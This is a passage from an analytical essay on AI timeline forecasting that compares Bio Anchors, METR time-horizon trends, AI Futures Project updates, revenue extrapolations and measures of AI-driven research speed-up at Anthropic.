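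One commenter on Alexander's post suspected that social pressure had fixed the answer in advance, and that Cotra would have adjusted some other number to keep a respectable date. Alexander doubted this because so little research on algorithmic progress existed in 2020. The arithmetic gives some support to his view that most of the error came from the available evidence. If Cotra had used the paper's 1.7 unchanged, and if 3.6 is the right starting figure, the twelve orders of magnitude would have taken about 18 years instead of 21.6. But she could have treated that evidence as much less certain. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out in 2022 that the model was overconfident because it treated variables such as algorithmic efficiency as single values rather than ranges. As a result, Alexander notes, it gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as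 today's median.

Computing has continued to grow. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record capacity of a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth of about 3.3 times a year. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on computing is quadrupling each year and OpenAI's is tripling. These figures cover whole sites and companies, not single training runs. Anthropic's spending reached almost $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, and if it kept quadrupling each year, it would pass $1 trillion in a little over two years. Spending can't grow that fast for much longer, so 10.7 times a year, which describes recent growth, is a poor assumption for the 2030s.

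### Whether the threshold mattered

Alexander concludes that algorithmic progress was "where all the action was" and that the choice of anchor hardly mattered. He argues that the high and low anchors cancelled out, and that the differences between task lengths were small compared with a distance of twelve orders of magnitude. The second point is wrong on Cotra's own numbers. Her short-horizon and long-horizon medians are seven orders of magnitude apart, more than half of the twelve. Crossing those seven would take 12.6 years at growth of 3.6 times a year, and 6.8 years at 10.7 times. Faster growth means an error in the threshold shifts the forecast by fewer years, but an error of this size would still be the difference between 2028 and 2035.

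The threshold also matters more in Crox's calculation than Alexander suggests. Alexander writes that Davidson's model predicts AGI in 2030 once Epoch AI's numbers replace the old ones. In Crox's report, the new growth rates alone moved the date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. To get to about 2030, Crox also reduced the computing required from 10³⁶ operations to about 2 × 10³², because he judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do between 1% and 10% of the tasks in AI research. About half of the revision therefore came from lowering the threshold, which he based on what AI systems could do rather than on new evidence about brains.

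Observed abilities can also rule out some of Cotra's anchors. At the measured rate, effective compute passed the lifetime anchor's median in about 2025, and transformative AI did not follow. Under Cotra's short-horizon anchor, practice on short tasks is enough to learn long ones, and at the measured rate its median isn't due until early 2028. Alexander thinks this anchor has failed too, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds, but that inference confuses the length of the tasks a model practises with the length of the tasks it can then do. If anything, language models are evidence for the short-horizon anchor, because they learned largely by predicting the next piece of text and can now work for hours.

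### The continuing dispute with Yudkowsky

A critic on the forum LessWrong replied that Alexander had been too generous. Multiplying rough guesses works when each is wrong by a factor of two or so, because some of the errors cancel, but averaging several guesses doesn't help if the method for producing them is unsound. The critic's main example was the evolution anchor. More than 90% of its computing comes from nematodes, tiny worms, and it is unclear why the number of worms should affect how hard it is to build an AI. The critic also argued that the change of method Yudkowsky described had already happened. Models now improve by computing for longer before they answer, and GPT-5 probably used less than ten times GPT-4's training compute, whereas earlier generations used about a hundred times as much as the one before.

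The worms are a fair reason to ignore that anchor, and a model that counts only training does miss gains from longer thinking. Another commenter replied that those gains are limited, because long thinking soon costs more than hiring a person. Yudkowsky had predicted a new source of progress, but he had also predicted that calculations like Cotra's would have no bearing on the date. Yet with measured growth rates, her framework gives dates in the early 2030s, which nobody would now consider absurd. He was right that Cotra's date was too late, but her framework did better than he expected.

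Yudkowsky then argued, in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, that Open Philanthropy's funding had depended on bad estimates of the time to AGI (a median of about thirty years) and the chance of ruin (below 10%). He asked insiders for evidence that people with shorter timelines had controlled substantial money before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. He did not accept conceding a 10% chance by 2036 as a defence, and compared it to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship announcing a 10% chance that the ship will sink within a week, while someone else tries to get people into the lifeboats.

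One person who knew the organisation agreed that those two numbers roughly described its beliefs in 2020, but thought they had little effect on grants for technical research. People usually want to act on the possibility that AI will come soon, because they have more influence over that outcome. Another reply argued that most AI safety funding had been aimed at shorter timelines and higher risks than Yudkowsky described. Both replies relied on recollections and impressions, without a count of grants, and Yudkowsky was not persuaded.

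Another commenter compared the two forecasters' records. Yudkowsky made an even-odds bet in 2017 that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030, and wrote in December 2022 that a child conceived then might not live to see kindergarten. The commenter took these to imply a median between 2028 and 2030, and calculated that Cotra's forecast would turn out closer if an AI able to take over the world arrived after 2037. Yudkowsky replied that he had held that nobody knew, and had said her dates were too late only because people pressed him for a direction. The bet is weak evidence of his median, because he described it at the time as not very serious.

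### Karnofsky's own dates

Karnofsky's estimate for 2036 predates Cotra's Bio Anchors report, which later supported it. As a reply in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* points out, in 2016 he already put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 above 10%, and wrote that this belief was important to how highly Open Philanthropy would prioritise the risks.

Karnofsky also judged the direction of the report's error correctly. In 2021, he thought its forecast for transformative AI was more likely to be too late than too early, and that the report was too pessimistic about task length. But he believed that such an unusual claim carried a burden of proof, so he preferred to err on the late side. He explained that he would normally give something a 60–65% probability if he would be "mildly surprised" for it not to happen, but that he lowered this to 50% for transformative AI by 2060.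 This made his median about five years later than the report's.

In his December 2021 reply to Yudkowsky, Karnofsky still gave a median of around 2060. He added that he knew several people who had drawn on the same report and expected transformative AI within fifteen years. He does not appear to have published new probabilities for 2036, 2060 and 2100 since then, so it is unclear from his own statements whether he has changed his mind. Alexander reports that Cotra had moved her median to 2040 by 2022.

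## Is there now a measure that trends toward transformative AI?

In 2021 Karnofsky saw no way to chart AI's abilities on an axis that experts would accept. The closest thing today is a chart from METR whose axis is in hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the 2025 paper that introduced it, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. This is close to the progression from one-second to ten-second tasks that Karnofsky expected to be confusing. But his version covered anything a person can do in that time, while METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

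### How METR measures a time horizon

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires skilled professionals to do each task as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates how long it would take. There are about 230 tasks, and none is longer than 30 hours. Each AI model attempts each task several times, and METR scores every attempt as a pass or a fail.

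METR then fits a curve to each model's results. If a task takes a person *t* hours, the model's chance of success is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*), where *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for *t* gives the length of task that the model completes with probability *p*:

*h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

At 50% the bracket equals 1, so the horizon is *h*. At 80% it equals a quarter, so the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if *β* is 1, and a tenth if *β* is 0.6. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours may therefore reach 80% only on tasks that take little more than an hour.

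AI agents usually finish tasks much faster than people, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for 12 hours. It also doesn't mean that the model has a 50% chance of success on every 12-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of around that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times also come to each task without background knowledge, so someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

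### From a trend to a date

The 2025 paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR revised its set of tasks and put the doubling time since 2023 at about 4.3 months, or about sevenfold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the revision, gives tenfold growth a year, equivalent to a doubling every 3.6 months, probably because it starts the trend later.

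In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its horizon at at least 16 hours. When METR added the model to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Extending the trend from 16 hours gives the following dates.

| Threshold | Doublings needed | If horizons double every 4.3 months | If horizons double every 7 months |
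|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 15 months, mid-2027 | 24 months, early 2028 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 30 months, September 2028 | 49 months, April 2030 |

Past measurements help in choosing a doubling time, but they don't show which threshold corresponds to AI that can automate research. The choice of threshold alone moves the date by 15 to 25 months.

Extrapolating less than a year ahead has also been hard. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. She started from the long-run trend and raised her estimate in case progress had sped up. Seven weeks later, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra called her forecasts for software much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). She didn't take the 12 hours literally,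 because the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, growing from 5.3 to 66 hours takes almost 16 months.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses METR's trend to estimate when what it calls an Automated Coder will arrive. This is AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather dismiss all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* extends the trend to a guessed threshold, then adjusts for the possibilities that growth in computing power and staff will slow and that AI will speed up its own development. It also allows for horizons growing faster than exponentially, because an AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. The model runs many simulations with different values for these factors. It then estimates how long AI would take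 to acquire "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them.

In April 2026 the group brought its dates forward. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Most of the reasons given in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) were measurements, such as results for new models and a shorter doubling time. But Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon he required from three years to one, "due to the impressiveness of Opus 4.6". If horizons doubled every four months, that cut would bring his date forward by about six months. The actual effect was probably smaller, because horizons grow faster than that in his model.

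Karnofsky wanted to keep impressions of AI systems out of the forecast, but Kokotajlo's revised threshold relies on one. His revision isn't unreasonable, since watching a model work is evidence about how long a horizon it would need to replace programmers. Crox lowered the requirement in Davidson's model for a similar reason. But another forecaster could watch the same model and leave the threshold at three years, so the disagreement between insiders that troubled Karnofsky in 2021 is now about the threshold rather than the axis.

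### Whether hours are a good axis

Some critics reject the chart altogether. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, concluded that using it to predict what future AI can do is misguided. Nathan Witkin, a research writer at New York University, argues in Transformer's *Against the METR graph* that METR's methods contain so many compounding errors that the chart should not change anyone's view of AI.

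Witkin's conclusion is too strong, because errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans affect the growth rate much less than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in these times, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but that would shift a forecast by only five months at the faster doubling time and eight at the slower one. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested.

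The measured horizon also depends on which tasks are included. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and leaving them out cuts the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR traced the drop to a few machine-learning problems on which the model did especially well, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them.

Multiplying task length by the same factor may also add more difficulty at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, multiplying the human time by a given factor adds roughly the same difficulty each time. This is mildly reassuring for an extrapolation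 that starts at 16 hours, but it can't show whether the pattern continues for tasks that take months.

Software is only part of research, which is a more serious problem for predicting when PASTA will arrive. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other sets of tasks, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. If AI's horizon on some essential part of research is a thousandth of its horizon on software, that part is ten doublings behind and would reach the same level three and a half to six years later.

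Data from inside AI companies suggest a smaller but still large gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with how well models do on real work at OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap of that size would delay the dates by about two years at the faster doubling time. But Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied, which would mean the delay is growing.

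*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that there is still no good vertical axis for a graph of AI progress. Each extra degree on a thermometer is the same amount of extra heat, but a small rise in a benchmark score can be a huge improvement in ability or hardly any. Benchmark scores can therefore rank models but can't show how much better one is than another. This is a strong objection to claims that progress is speeding up or slowing down. It is a weaker objection to forecasts of when a measure will reach a given value. Those need only a regular trend and a reason to care about the value, so even an unevenly marked thermometer could be used to predict when Karnofsky's pan of water would boil.

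The Epoch Capabilities Index covers more kinds of ability than METR's chart. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, and the best score on it had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous record. The AI Futures Project now uses the index as its main scale and assumes that each tenfold increase in training computation adds a fixed number of points. This assumption connects the index to effective compute, the quantity Bio Anchors is based on.

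However, no score on the index corresponds to being able to do research, and a high score doesn't guarantee useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None, including the two that top the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### Whether a trend needs a cause

Revenue is a measure that nobody disputes. In late 2025, the leading AI companies earned about $20 billion a year, and their revenue was growing by a factor of 4.1 a year. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, close to the world's annual output, around the end of 2031. The AI Futures Project gives this calculation some weight but points out that nobody knows how much revenue would indicate AGI. Growth has since been faster. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts it at a factor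 of 3.2 in 2024, 4.7 in 2025 and an annualised 8 in early 2026.

A critic in an online debate in May 2026 argued against this kind of reasoning using Anthropic's revenue as an example. Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown 300-fold in three years, from $100 million to $30 billion. Another three years of growth at that rate would bring it to $9 trillion, and three more to $2.7 quadrillion, about 24 times current world output. The world economy isn't growing nearly fast enough for that, so either its trend or Anthropic's has to break. The critic concluded that a trend is no evidence about the future without an explanation of what causes it and why the cause will last.

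The critic also wrongly claimed that a sandwich chain with $4.2 billion in revenue would overtake the United States economy in thirty years if it grew by 15% a year. Its revenue would reach only about $280 billion. The critic's general point still holds, though, and Karnofsky would probably accept most of it, since his own climate example relies on a known cause.

Someone replied that the objection weakens as revenue approaches amounts that only very general AI could earn, and suggested that $1–3 trillion a year with strong growth would be fairly strong evidence. That is reasonable, but revenue would then signal transformative AI only when it had nearly arrived, which is less useful than an earlier warning. To project revenue much further, a forecaster has to assume that AI will be able to do most jobs, which is the point in dispute.

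The time-horizon forecasts are stronger in this respect because the forecasters propose causes for the trend. The AI Futures model connects horizons to growth in computing power and to AI's help with research, so its forecast can change if either one does. *METR Time Horizons* also forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable fraction of computing budgets and can no longer expand so quickly. These explanations may be wrong, but people can check them against data.

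### Measuring AI research directly

By August 2026 the AI Futures forecasters had lost some confidence in time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear which horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at the leading companies. The simple version of this extrapolation assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date in the spring of 2028.

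The threshold is less of a problem here, because raising it from 20 to 32 adds only three and a half months. But the present uplift is very uncertain. The AI Futures Project cites a METR study that found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought too low, and a survey of Anthropic's staff in which the average answer was 4. With Kokotajlo's other numbers, an Automated Coder is 13 months away if the present uplift is 4, and 44 months away if it is 1.04.

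Neither source is reliable. METR (2026) thinks that one of Anthropic's staff surveys provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and framing. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that METR's own experiments have suffered because some developers refused to take part, or held back tasks, when they expected AI to help a lot. A newer design avoids this problem by giving everybody AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants tried to make a training script run faster, using either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This comparison is cleaner, but it covers only one task and measures the gain over an older model rather than over working without AI.

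Anthropic's estimate of the share of its research that AI leads comes closer to measuring PASTA. The company reported in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Unlike a time horizon, this measure has an obvious endpoint, 100%. If the ratio of work Claude led to work it didn't kept growing at the rate implied by a rise from 1% to 26%, Claude's share would reach 90% in about February 2027 and 99% in about June. But two data points are a poor basis for a projection, and the last tasks to be automated may be much harder than the first. People also supervised the work Claude led, and Anthropic relied on ratings by its own models.

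METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether Anthropic's models were also improving faster. METR used an index that combines many tests, most of them with clear goals and checkable results. The models had been gaining about 15 points a year, and since October 2025 they have gained about 29, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. That is 1.9 times as fast, but other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. Outsiders can't check that guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

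Lifland and colleagues took the assessment to mean that AI had sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier pace. Under even their most aggressive model, the chance of this happening by then had been less than 4%. The assessment was their main reason for expecting a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was running at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, their scenario in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. By November the group thought that AI's contribution to progress was five months ahead of the scenario. Much of this depends on METR's central estimate. If the total speed-up were 1.3 times, which METR would not find surprising, and AI still caused 80% of it, AI would have sped up progress to only 1.24 times its earlier pace.

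Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also thinks the assessment is strong evidence that full automation of AI research is closer. He is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold AI researchers back.

AI also seems to be weakest at the parts of research that are hardest to score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's newest results, which include longer and more open-ended tasks. The exponential trend continued for some abilities. But when models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, the researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Scientists routinely choose what to test, and PASTA would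 have to do so too.

Faster coding also doesn't speed up everything that depends on code. If half the time on a project goes into other work, even instant coding can only double its speed. In September 2026, MIT Sloan reported on a study by the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang. They found that outside the AI companies, AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.
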